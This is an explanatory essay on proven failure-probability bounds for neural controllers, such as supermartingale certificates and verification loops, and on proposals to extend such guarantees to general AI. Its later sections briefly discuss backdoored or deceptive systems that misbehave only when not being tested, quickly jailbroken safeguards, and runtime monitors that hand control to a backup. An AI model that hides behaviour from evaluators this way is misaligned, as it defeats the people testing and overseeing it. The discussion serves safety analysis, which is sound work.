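# Certified failure probabilities for neural controllers as a model for quantified safety claims about general AI

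## What a certified failure probability states

Control engineering deals with devices that steer physical systems, such as thermostats, autopilots, and the motor that keeps a balancing robot upright. The controller is the rule that chooses an action based on the system's current state. In much recent work the controller is a neural network, which engineers usually train by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts the network by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Such networks can perform very well on average, but they come with no guarantee about rare failures, which are what people worry about in a car or a surgical robot.

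A certified failure probability is a proven upper bound on the probability that a controller fails in a stated model of its surroundings. Researchers can now prove such bounds for small systems. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) reports verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999%. Several proposals for safe advanced AI, including *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), ask for claims of the same form about far more general systems. Work in both fields is motivated by the limits of testing. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), a paper on controllers that act in continuous time, calls empirical performance alone insufficient, particularly in safety-critical applications, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue the same about tests of AI systems.

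### The closed loop

Engineers describe a system by its state $x$, a list of numbers. For a pendulum on a motor the list has two entries, the angle and the angular velocity. The neural controller $\pi$, also called a policy, maps the state to an action, and the environment answers with the next state:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), w_t)$$

Here $f$ is the dynamics, the rule by which the state changes, and $w_t$ is the noise, a random disturbance at step $t$. The noise model is the probability distribution from which $w_t$ is drawn independently at every step. The controller and environment form a closed-loop system because each action changes the next state the controller receives. One error may therefore lead to a state where the controller errs again, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph is no more likely to mislabel the next.

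The noise term $w$ represents real randomness, such as wind, and also whatever the modeller left out of $f$. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) points out that models are usually imperfect approximations built from observed data, and that modellers use random disturbances to account for the resulting uncertainty. This assumes that the omissions behave like independent random draws.

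Once somebody has fixed the dynamics, the controller, the noise model and a starting state $x_0$, probability theory assigns a probability to every event one might ask about, and no further judgement enters. The event of interest here is that the system arrives at a target set $X_T$ before it enters an unsafe set $X_U$. Its probability is the reach-avoid probability:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x_0}\{\text{for some } t:\ x_t \in X_T,\ \text{and } x_s \notin X_U \text{ for all } s \le t\}$$

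The system fails if it enters the unsafe set before reaching the target, or if it never reaches the target. The condition "for some $t$" doesn't limit the number of steps, so the claim covers an infinite time horizon. Other methods prove claims only about a fixed number of steps.

Nobody has a formula for this probability for a neural controller in a continuous space, so the software proves a conservative bound on it. A bound is sound if the true probability, within the model, cannot be worse than the bound, though it may be much better. If the software fails to prove a bound, we can't conclude anything about the controller, and the algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues returns "Unknown".

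### The six parts of a certified number

One of the benchmarks in that paper is an inverted pendulum, which the motor must keep near upright. The controller is a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units. The authors report the result as a single figure in a table, 92.1%. Written out in full, with angles in radians, the claim is roughly this:

> The claim assumes that the pendulum obeys the stated equations of motion and receives a small random disturbance from a fixed distribution at every step. From any starting angle and angular velocity between −0.3 and 0.3, the controller has at least a 92.1% probability of bringing both to between −0.2 and 0.2 before the pendulum tilts 0.6 or more to either side while at rest or moving outward. There is no limit on the number of steps this may take.

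That sentence has six parts: the dynamics, the noise model, the initial set, the specification (what counts as success and failure), the horizon and the threshold. People tend to quote the threshold, which means nothing unless the other five parts are all given.

Take away the initial set, and the claim becomes false. A pendulum that starts at an angle of 0.65, moving outward, has already failed, so its chance of success is zero. The theorem holds for every start in the stated square, which makes 92.1% a floor for the worst of them. (Some starts are trivial, since the target lies inside the initial set and a pendulum that begins there has succeeded at step zero.)

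The specification is narrower than the word "safe" suggests, because it covers only what happens until the system reaches the target region. A pendulum that reaches the region and falls over a minute later counts as a success. Žikelić and colleagues note that their method can also bound the probability of ever entering the unsafe set if the target region is left empty, but that is a different theorem and may give a different bound.

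A failure probability needs a stated time horizon, because a controller that is unlikely to fail in one step can still be almost certain to fail over many. If a controller has an independent 0.1% chance of failing at each step, its chance of surviving 5,000 steps is below 1%. At the pendulum's time step of 0.05 seconds, 5,000 steps take about four minutes.

Another benchmark from the same paper, a simple two-dimensional system with a certified figure of 93.3%, shows why the noise model matters. Its noise has a triangular distribution, so small disturbances are the most likely, larger ones are less likely, and those beyond a fixed limit have zero probability. After scaling, the limit is 0.01 in the first coordinate, in a state space that runs from −1.5 to 1.5. The 93.3% therefore doesn't account for a disturbance of 0.02 in that coordinate, and a reader who saw only the percentage couldn't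 tell that the model excludes it.

A certified probability depends on the system's dynamics even in places the system rarely visits. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) describes a warehouse robot with a proof that it gets from one room to the next without hitting a wall, with probability at least 0.88. An unidentified obstacle then appears in a neighbouring room, off the robot's route, and nobody knows how the robot would now behave there. The old proof no longer applies, and *VeRecycle* can prove a probability of only at least 0.70 for the same robot and controller. The provable bound has fallen, though the robot's real chance of success may not have changed at all.

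The certified number also depends on the proof method. When Žikelić and colleagues ran a simpler extension of an older method on the pendulum task, the best bound it could certify was 47.9%. That method learned its own controller, so some of the gap to 92.1% may reflect a worse controller. A low certified number can result from a bad controller or a weak proof, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

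### Failure probability, statistical confidence and trust in the model

Three quantities can all appear in print as "99%", and they answer different questions.

The pendulum's 92.1% is a lower bound on the probability of success in the model. From any permitted start, at least 92.1% of the model's runs succeed in the long run. The bound applies to a real pendulum only as far as the model's equations and noise distribution are right.

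A failure rate estimated from a sample comes with a confidence level, while a proven bound does not need one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, from which one may conclude that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles. If failures occur independently at exactly that rate, the car still has about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one, so the test supports the claim with only 63% confidence. Reaching 95% would take about three million miles without a failure. Žikelić and colleagues make the same distinction between their own work and earlier methods that use a backup controller, in which an algorithm finds, with probability $1-\delta$, an action that is safe with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is a failure probability and $\delta$ is the chance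 that unlucky sampling gave the algorithm a wrong result. The pendulum proof has no $\delta$ because the verifying software computes bounds that cover every state and every possible disturbance instead of sampling them.

A safety claim also requires confidence that the model is right, which neither a proof nor a clean test run supplies. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the million-mile estimate stops being valid if human drivers grow more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. They offer a simple correction for proofs. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, then a policy that provably meets its specification over $n$ steps should meet it in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at one in ten thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90%, even if the proof is flawless.

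Doubt about the model quickly outweighs the other two quantities. Suppose a proof guarantees success with probability 99.9999%, and an engineer is 99% sure that the model behind it is right. The highest success probability she can claim for the real system is the product of the two, which leaves a failure probability that could be just over 1%. Raising the proof's threshold cannot bring that figure below 1%.

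Often there is also no good basis for a figure like the engineer's 99%. Uncertainty to which no single probability distribution is assigned is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. For example, there may be no defensible odds for how a city's drivers will react to a new kind of vehicle, as there are for the roll of a die. A Bayesian could put weights on the possible reactions anyway and average over them. Dalrymple and colleagues want a model to handle both kinds of uncertainty, and they use sets for the Knightian kind. Instead of one distribution for how a person behaves, the model lists a class of possible behaviours, and the proof must hold for each of them. Statisticians call such a collection of distributions an ambiguity set, and the resulting bound is the one for its worst member.

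The control problem already contains limited forms of this. The pendulum theorem holds for every starting state in the square, without assigning probabilities to them. The warehouse robot's bound of 0.70 holds for any behaviour in the affected room, provided that nothing changed elsewhere. Allowing for any behaviour there weakened the bound by 18 percentage points, and in general a wider set of possible processes gives a weaker bound. If the true process lies outside the set, the model is misspecified, and the worst case over the set gives no bound for the true process.

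### From the pendulum to a general AI system

The AI proposal has three components, and each has a counterpart in the pendulum problem. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions change its environment, and it corresponds to the dynamics and the noise model together. Dalrymple and colleagues define it as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, so it can represent Knightian uncertainty. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, or how probable they are allowed to be. In their definition, it assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the reach-avoid probability. The verifier is the procedure that computes or bounds that value, like the software that proved the 92.1%. The AI system itself corresponds to the controller,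 but the general policy receives only observations and may act on its whole history, whereas the pendulum's network receives the full state and needs no memory.

| Part of the claim | Inverted pendulum | General AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Equations of motion | World model |
| Noise model | One fixed distribution | World model, possibly with a set of distributions |
| Initial set | A square of angles and velocities | The present state of the world, inferred from data |
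| Specification | A target square and two unsafe rectangles | Safety specification |
| Horizon | Infinite | Part of the safety specification |
| Threshold | 92.1% | A permitted range for the verifier's result |

The formal definition has no separate place for the initial set, a difficulty that Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere. They note that even a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that have to be measured. The threshold is easier to specify than to justify. They want it to reflect society's tolerance for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation.

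An engineer can fill in every row of the table for the pendulum in an afternoon. It is less clear which of the six parts anyone can fill in for an open-ended agent, meaning an AI system whose tasks, actions and surroundings nobody has fixed in advance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes the example of a household robot for people who need support at home. Its specification requires the robot to clean, tidy and fetch things while "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and its world model covers the various layouts of homes and the constraints on the robot. The example gives no noise distribution, initial set, horizon or threshold, which is reasonable for what Dalrymple and colleagues intend as a sketch. Its specification also relies on the word "harm", whereas the pendulum's specification used two rectangles.

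## How a bound is computed for a neural controller

Since no formula gives the pendulum's success probability, Žikelić and colleagues bound it with a certificate, a function $V$ that assigns a number to every state. If $V$ satisfies a few inequalities about a single step of the motion, a theorem turns them into a bound over an unlimited number of steps. Researchers may find $V$ by any means they like, guesswork included, because the proof depends only on checking it. (The main alternative is a finite abstraction, which replaces the continuous system with a finite Markov model and computes the probability there.)

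### The conditions on the certificate

$V$ works roughly as a measure of danger. To prove a success probability of at least $p$, it has to satisfy four conditions:

- $V(x) \ge 0$ at every state.
- $V(x) \le 1$ at every initial state.
- $V(x) \ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ at every unsafe state.
- For some fixed $\epsilon > 0$, $\ \mathbb{E}_w[V(f(x,\pi(x),w))] \le V(x) - \epsilon\ $ at every state outside the target where $V(x) \le \frac{1}{1-p}$.

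The left side of the last condition is the value of $V$ after one more step, averaged over the noise. A disturbance may increase $V$ on a particular step, but on average $V$ must fall by at least $\epsilon$. Probability theorists call a process a supermartingale if its expected next value never exceeds its present value, so Žikelić and colleagues call $V$ a reach-avoid supermartingale.

For systems without noise, engineers have long used Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that fall at every step, so the system can never return to a level it has left. Noise generally rules out that guarantee. The bound relies instead on the ratio between $1/(1-p)$, the least $V$ may be at an unsafe state, and 1, the most it may be at the start. For the pendulum's 92.1%, that ratio is about 12.7, so in every failing run $V$ must rise from at most 1 to at least 12.7 against a downward drift.

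A system with a single number as its state is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the controller halves the deviation at each step and noise then disturbs it:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t$$

Here $w_t$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The system starts between −0.5 and 0.5, the target is the interval from −0.25 to 0.25, and every state with $|x| \ge 1$ is unsafe. One candidate is $V(x) = 4x^2$. It is never negative, at most 1 on the initial states, and at least 4 on the unsafe ones, which corresponds to $p = 0.75$. Since the variance of $w$ is 0.04, the expected next value is $x^2 + 0.16$. The expected decrease is therefore $3x^2 - 0.16$, which is at least 0.0275 everywhere outside the target. All four conditions hold, so the system reaches its target safely with probability at least 75%.

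### Why the conditions prove the bound

The proof tracks the value of $V$ along a run and applies two stopping rules. When the state enters the target, the proof sets the tracked value to 0 and keeps it there. When $V$ reaches the ceiling $1/(1-p)$, the proof freezes the tracked value there. The resulting process is never negative, and its expected next value never exceeds its current value.

Let $q$ be the probability that a run ever hits the ceiling. Those runs alone contribute $q/(1-p)$ to the average running value, and the other runs cannot contribute a negative amount. But the average started at $V(x_0)$, which is at most 1, and it cannot have risen since. Hence

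$$q \cdot \frac{1}{1-p} \;\le\; V(x_0) \;\le\; 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \le 1-p.$$

A gambler who starts with one dollar, cannot borrow, and can play only games that don't favour her has at most a 10% chance of ever holding ten dollars, whichever games she chooses. By the same reasoning, since $V$ is at or above the ceiling on every unsafe state, the system has at most a $1-p$ chance of entering the unsafe set before it reaches the target.

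A run that does neither and continues forever would also count as a failure, but the fixed decrease $\epsilon$ rules this out. The run's value starts at no more than 1, can't go below zero, and falls in expectation by at least $\epsilon$ per step while the run continues. The expected number of steps before the run stops is therefore at most $1/\epsilon$, or about 36 in the hand-worked example. This means that a run stops with probability 1. Since it stops at the ceiling with probability at most $1-p$, it reaches the target with probability at least $p$.

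The same argument shows that the probability of failure from any starting state $x$ is at most $(1-p)V(x)$. A certificate thus gives an upper bound on the system's risk at every state, but the proof doesn't show how far the bound is above the true risk.

### The learner and the verifier

For a neural controller nobody can guess a formula like $4x^2$. Žikelić and colleagues make $V$ a neural network too, and run two programs in a loop:

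1. Reinforcement learning gives the controller a starting point, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for entering the unsafe set.
2. A learner adjusts $V$, and usually the controller along with it, to reduce the violations of the conditions at a finite collection of states. It estimates the expected next value of $V$ by averaging over a few sampled disturbances.
3. A verifier tests the conditions over the whole state space.
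4. If the test fails, the verifier adds the offending states to the learner's collection and makes its own grid finer, and the loop returns to the learner.

The loop runs until it produces a proof or reaches the time limit, which is three hours in the experiments. Non-negativity doesn't need to be checked because the network's output layer can't produce a negative number.

The learner proves nothing. It looks at finitely many states and finitely many disturbances, and a candidate that looks perfect on all of them may still fail in between, so soundness depends entirely on the verifier. The verifier also evaluates $V$ at finitely many points, a grid in which no state is further than $\tau$ from a grid point, but it adds a safety margin that covers the gaps. The margin comes from Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the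 change in its input. With constants $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ for the certificate, the dynamics and the controller, the expected decrease at a state can differ from that at the nearest grid point by at most $\tau K$, where

$$K = L_V\,(L_f\,(L_\pi + 1) + 1).$$

So the verifier requires a little more than the theorem does at each relevant grid point $\tilde{x}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[V(f(\tilde{x}, \pi(\tilde{x}), w))\big] < V(\tilde{x}) - \tau K$$

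If this holds at the grid point, the ordinary decrease condition holds at every state around it. The verifier uses interval arithmetic for the initial and unsafe sets. It passes a whole grid cell through the network as a range of inputs and gets back a range guaranteed to contain every output.

The noise distribution enters the proof at exactly one place, the expectation on the left of that inequality. The other three conditions concern $V$ alone. Since the verifier can't compute the expectation of a neural network exactly, it cuts the range of possible disturbances into cells and assumes the worst within each:

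$$\mathbb{E}_w[V(f(\tilde{x},\pi(\tilde{x}),w))] \;\le\; \sum_{C} \mathbb{P}(w \in C)\cdot \sup_{w \in C} V(f(\tilde{x},\pi(\tilde{x}),w))$$

The weights $\mathbb{P}(w \in C)$ come from the assumed distribution, and any error in them would directly change the certified bound. The learner also draws its samples from this distribution, but an error in the samples would only produce poor candidates for the verifier to reject.

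All the approximations are conservative. The Lipschitz constants are upper bounds, the intervals are wider than the true ranges, and the verifier uses the worst point in each noise cell. The verifier may therefore reject a valid certificate if its grid is too coarse.

With this loop, Žikelić and colleagues certified 90.4% for a third task, collision avoidance, in which an agent has to reach its target without hitting either of two obstacles. They also tested the loop on poor controllers, pre-trained for only 20 rounds instead of 100. When they held the controller fixed and trained only the certificate, they got no proof on any of the three tasks. When they let the loop retrain the controller too, they certified 96.7% on the simple two-dimensional system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but still got no proof on the pendulum. The loop is therefore better at producing controllers it can certify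 than at certifying controllers built by others. The 96.7% is higher than the 93.3% that the same system got after full pre-training, which suggests that luck in training can change a certified figure by a few percentage points.

### From 92% to 99.9999%

Certifying high thresholds with this method takes a lot of computation. For $p = 99.9999\%$, $V$ must be at least $1/(1-p)$, or one million, on the unsafe set and at most 1 on the initial set. The pendulum's two sets are only 0.3 apart, so $V$ would need a slope of more than three million somewhere between them. The slope enters the margin $\tau K$ through $L_V$, and only an extremely fine grid can keep the margin small. The verifier also uses a single value of $L_V$ for the whole space, so a steep slope near the unsafe set increases the margin even where $V$ is small and nearly flat.

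Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. Write $U = \log V$. The conditions become $U \le 0$ on the initial states, $U \ge \log\frac{1}{1-p}$ on the unsafe states, and

$$\log \mathbb{E}_w\big[e^{U(f(x,\pi(x),w))}\big] \le U(x) - \epsilon$$

outside the target. The theorem hasn't changed, since $e^U$ is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale. But the network now has to climb to only 13.8 instead of a million, and for the pendulum's sets the smallest possible slope drops to about 46. The margin also becomes proportional, because a small move in the state multiplies $V$ by a bounded factor, so the allowance is small wherever $V$ is small. In a numerical example with $p = 99.99\%$, Badings and colleagues find that this permits a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, which in two dimensions means about 3,600 times fewer points. The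 catch is that an average of exponentials gives extra weight to rare bad disturbances, which makes the decrease condition harder to meet than it would be for the plain average of $U$. In practice the gain from the smaller numbers far outweighs this.

Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks. The exact constant is intractable, so the usual substitute multiplies together the largest stretch of each layer. This product is usually too large, because the input that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. They weight the neurons by how much they affect later layers and treat part of each activation as linear, which reduces the computed constant for a toy network from 10 to 4.

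They ran every task with ten random seeds and limited each run to 30 minutes, except for the four-dimensional system. The table gives the highest probability they report for each task.

| System | State dimensions | Certified success probability | Time | Runs that produced a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 s | 10 of 10 |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 s | 9 of 10 |
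| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s | 10 of 10 |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s | 10 of 10 |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 s | 10 of 10 |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 s | 9 of 10 |
| Four-dimensional system | 4 | 99.99% | under 90 min | 5 of 10 |

On the pendulum, most of the improvement came from the logarithm. With neither improvement, the paper's version of the older method proved 80% but failed at 90%. Better Lipschitz constants alone raised this to 90%, while the logarithm alone raised it to 99.9999%, in 218 seconds. With both improvements, proving a higher probability takes little extra time. The linear system took 47 seconds at 80% and 42 seconds at 99.9999%. Adding a dimension increases the time much more, and on the planar robot at least three of the ten runs failed to prove 99.9999% within the time limit.

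The pendulum's certified failure probability fell from 7.9% to one in a million in two years, on nominally the same benchmark. The controllers differ, so some of the improvement may come from better control. But most of it probably comes from a tighter proof, because a controller that really let the pendulum fall in one run out of thirteen would be clearly bad.

### Continuous time, and proofs built into training

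Everything so far concerns a system that moves in discrete steps, and a proof about step 10 and step 11 is silent on what the pendulum does in between. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, carried the method over to systems that move continuously under a constant stream of random disturbance. For a one-dimensional system with drift $b(x)$ and noise of strength $\sigma(x)$, the one-step expectation gives way to the expected rate of change of $V$:

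$$\mathcal{G}V(x) = b(x)\,V'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(x)^2\,V''(x)$$

This quantity must be negative wherever $V$ had to fall on average in the discrete version. If $V$ is at most $\alpha$ on the initial states and at least $\beta$ on the unsafe ones, the system reaches its target safely with probability at least $1 - \alpha/\beta$. A second pair of levels of $V$, inside the target, bounds the probability that the system then stays there, which the pendulum theorem in the previous section did not bound.

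Noise enters through the term with $\sigma^2$. The framework requires the noise to be Brownian motion, whose increments are Gaussian, so the modeller chooses only its strength. Noise can even stabilise a system. Neustroev and colleagues give the example of a quantity that grows exponentially on its own but shrinks towards zero when enough noise is added in proportion to its size. They trained certificates for two systems, an inverted pendulum and a two-dimensional geometric Brownian motion, a process best known as a model of stock prices. One pass of the verifier took about 15 seconds on the pendulum and 21 on the other system, and a certificate needed between three and eleven passes on average.

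The controller in the pendulum example was already trained. *Training with Hard Constraints* covers training the controller as well. The training program divides the state space into cells and uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on the worst violation of the conditions in each cell. The training loss is the sum of these bounds, so a loss of zero proves that no state violates a condition, and no separate verifier is needed. To limit the number of cells, the program splits only those with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

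This method took 14 seconds to certify 95% on the two-dimensional Brownian system, 11 minutes in three dimensions, 71 minutes in four and almost 32 hours in five. On the two-dimensional pendulum it took about seven minutes. The method of Neustroev and colleagues took about two, but ran out of memory in three dimensions. Joint training of the controller and certificate also reached 95%, in about 23 hours, on a three-dimensional model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft moving from near-hover to forward flight.

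A much faster variant in the same paper gives a figure of 99.9994% for a ten-dimensional system in a minute and a half, but it proves less. It samples a million states and fits the last layer of the certificate so that the conditions hold at all of them. Statistical theory then gives 99.9999999% confidence that the conditions hold everywhere except on a set that makes up at most about 0.013% of the state space, by the measure used for sampling. Nobody knows where that set is or what happens inside it. A supermartingale argument needs the decrease condition at every state the system may visit before it stops, and a controller could steer the system into that set. The 99.9994% follows only if the conditions also hold there, so it is not a certified bound in the sense that the 95% figures are.

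All these methods construct $V$ from scratch. Reinforcement learning already produces a similar object, the value function, which gives the total reward a controller can expect from each state, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under the right reward, negating the value function and adding a constant gives a certificate. For a controller that has to reach a set and remain there, the reward is 1 for every step spent in the set. The expected value then rises as the system approaches the set, so $W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \text{value}$ falls in expectation, as a certificate should. This would replace a difficult constrained search with a routine part of reinforcement learning, followed by a check.

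So far the result covers only properties that hold with probability 1, so it cannot produce a figure such as 92.1%. The theorem also assumes that the controller satisfies the property and requires a bound on its average time to reach the goal, so a learned value function is only a candidate until somebody checks it. Abate and colleagues experiment on finite grid worlds, where one can solve for the value function exactly. The check might be delicate on a continuous space. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an average of 100 steps to the goal, the theorem guarantees a decrease of about 0.004 per step in a function that may range from 0 to 100, and a grid verifier would need a margin smaller than that decrease.

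### A sound bound can be very loose

Take the system $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t$ again, but start it at 0, remove the target, and ask how likely it is to leave the interval between −1 and 1 within a given number of steps. With $V(x) = x^2$, the expected next value is $0.25x^2 + 0.04$. Near zero this is higher than $V(x)$, so $V$ alone is no longer a supermartingale, but it never rises by more than 0.04 per step on average. For a horizon of $T$ steps, one can therefore add an allowance that shrinks as time passes:

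$$V(x_t) + 0.04\,(T - t)$$

This quantity never rises in expectation. It starts at $0.04\,T$, and it must reach at least 1 for the system to become unsafe. By the casino argument, the probability of failure within $T$ steps is at most $0.04\,T$. This bound is 0.04 for one step and 0.40 for ten. From 25 steps onwards it is at least 1 and therefore uninformative.

The true risk is easy to calculate here. In the long run $x$ has variance $0.04/(1-0.25) \approx 0.053$ and standard deviation 0.23, so the boundary is 4.33 standard deviations from the centre. The chance of being outside at any given step is about 1.5 in 100,000, and the chance of being outside at any point in ten steps is at most 0.015%. The proved bound of 40% is therefore too high by a factor of more than 2,600, even though the proof is correct.

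The function $x^2$ is a poor measure of risk. At $x = 0.5$ it puts the failure probability at 25%, although the chance that the next step lands outside is about one in 11,000. A function that is flat in the middle and steep near the edge gives a tighter bound. With $V(x) = e^{6x^2} - 1$, the expected rise is at most 0.39 per step and the unsafe threshold is $e^6 - 1 \approx 402$, so the bound for ten steps is $3.9/402$, just under 1%. The system has not changed, and the new bound is still about 60 times too high. It also depends more on the noise model, because the expectation of $x^2$ depends only on the variance of the noise, while that of $e^{6x^2}$ depends on how quickly the tails of the noise decay.

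Neural certificates have the same weakness, but nobody knows the true probability, though simulation gives a hint. For the four systems on which *Training with Hard Constraints* reports joint training, every simulated run succeeded, against a certified 95%. Part of that gap exists because training stops once it reaches the 95% target. The rest could be slack in the proof or failures too rare for the simulations to catch, and neither the certificate nor the simulations can distinguish between them.

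A loose bound can make a good controller miss a safety threshold. A rule that accepted only systems with a certified ten-step failure probability below 1% would reject the scalar system if its engineer used $x^2$ to compute the bound, but accept the same system if she used $e^{6x^2} - 1$.

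## The case for guarantees built on world models

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently capable or dangerous AI systems to demonstrate that their systems stay within the level of risk society accepts. They call this approach guaranteed safe AI. The paper's seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Alessandro Abate, who also works on neural certificates like those in the previous section.

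### The definition

Under their Definition 3.1, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together, subject to three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on a probability, an asymptotic guarantee or some comparable assurance.
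3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should overestimate what could happen rather than underestimate it.

The third criterion is the hardest to meet, and the verifier can't check it because the verifier works only with the model it receives. It is easy to meet for the pendulum, whose specification involves only an angle and a velocity. For the household robot, someone has to think of everything in a home that could lead to an injury.

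The definition does not require anyone to understand the AI system or trust its motives. A developer can run the verifier on each output before it takes effect, and the proof is then about what that output would do in the world model.

### The levels of world models and verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if somebody built it successfully:

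| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
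| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

A proof that a program always returns a sorted list is roughly a level 5 claim, since it doesn't refer to the program's surroundings. Few claims about physical harm could leave the surroundings out. One system may also mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The authors place models engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5. For the pendulum, level 3 seems closer, since nobody has derived its noise distribution from physics.

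Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10. Level 0 provides no quantitative guarantee, and levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from improvised checks to automated attacks that exploit the network's internal states. At levels 6 and 7 the verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but nobody can tell how much it has covered at any given time. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered. At level 9 the verifier produces a sound bound on the probability of failure. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check.

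The paper treats levels 8 to 10 as necessary for strong guarantees. The pendulum's certificate is at level 9, while the faster sampling method from the previous section is closer to level 8. It doesn't require level 10, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that no human could follow.

The two scales are independent, so a developer could prove a flawless level 9 bound about a level 1 simulator that nobody understands.

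### Proofs down to the hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, had already published a more ambitious version of its argument. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. It starts from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, so people can let an AI they don't trust search for proofs and then check its proofs with a small, simple program.

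Tegmark and Omohundro propose three steps. First, AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge, as neural networks already do. Other AI tools then rewrite these discoveries as proof-carrying code, which is software that can output a proof that it meets a formal specification. Finally, the industry adopts hardware that runs only this code. They expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Control engineers have instead proved bounds about the networks themselves, but only for small ones.

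The hardware is meant to stop misuse as well as accidents. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory synthesise it and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the plot could fail at any stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". This holds within the model used in the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose extending the proofs to the hardware, using chips and sensors whose specifications follow from physics and which erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. That closes some gaps, but the world model then has to include the physics of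 a chip under attack.

The proposal also needs an enormous number of proofs, which both teams expect AI to supply. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a system that interacts only with a theorem prover and a growing library of formal facts. Keeping it from acting in the outside world during training should limit the danger of making it very good at proofs. The specifications are a separate problem. Tegmark and Omohundro put off formalising requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and recommend starting with easier ones, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

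### What tests leave open, and what other industries require

The first argument for guarantees built on world models is that testing can find dangerous behaviour but can't show that none remains. Evaluators tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a malicious developer could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger, and that an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

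More testing helps with rare failures, as it did for the self-driving car, but not against a system that can recognise a test. If a system misbehaves only when it sees some feature that never occurs in testing, its measured failure rate will be zero however many tests are run. The statistics assume that testing and deployment draw on the same situations, and a deceptive system exploits any difference between them. Even an honest system will meet new situations over a long deployment, partly because powerful AI creates them.

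A proof that covers every input also covers any hidden trigger, even one nobody has thought of. This is the most persuasive part of the case, though it shows only that tests are insufficient, not that proofs are within reach. The proposal would keep testing alongside proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue from other fields of engineering, where aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have to meet strict safety standards before anyone may use them. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas the modern failure rate is below 0.4% per decade. They credit a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering, though better materials and inspection presumably helped too. The comparison is a good reason to demand quantified safety claims from AI developers, but it is weaker evidence that they could produce them. Engineers can measure the strength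 of steel and the weight of traffic, and they don't have to worry that a bridge will exploit errors in their calculations, as an AI system might.

### Does an explicit assumption yield a number?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy is open to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Each strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit.

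Because the assumptions are explicit, a regulator or a member of the public can challenge them, and states that distrust each other can check the same certificate, much as they verify compliance with nuclear treaties. During deployment, a monitor can also compare incoming observations with the world model and hand control to a trusted backup if they don't match.

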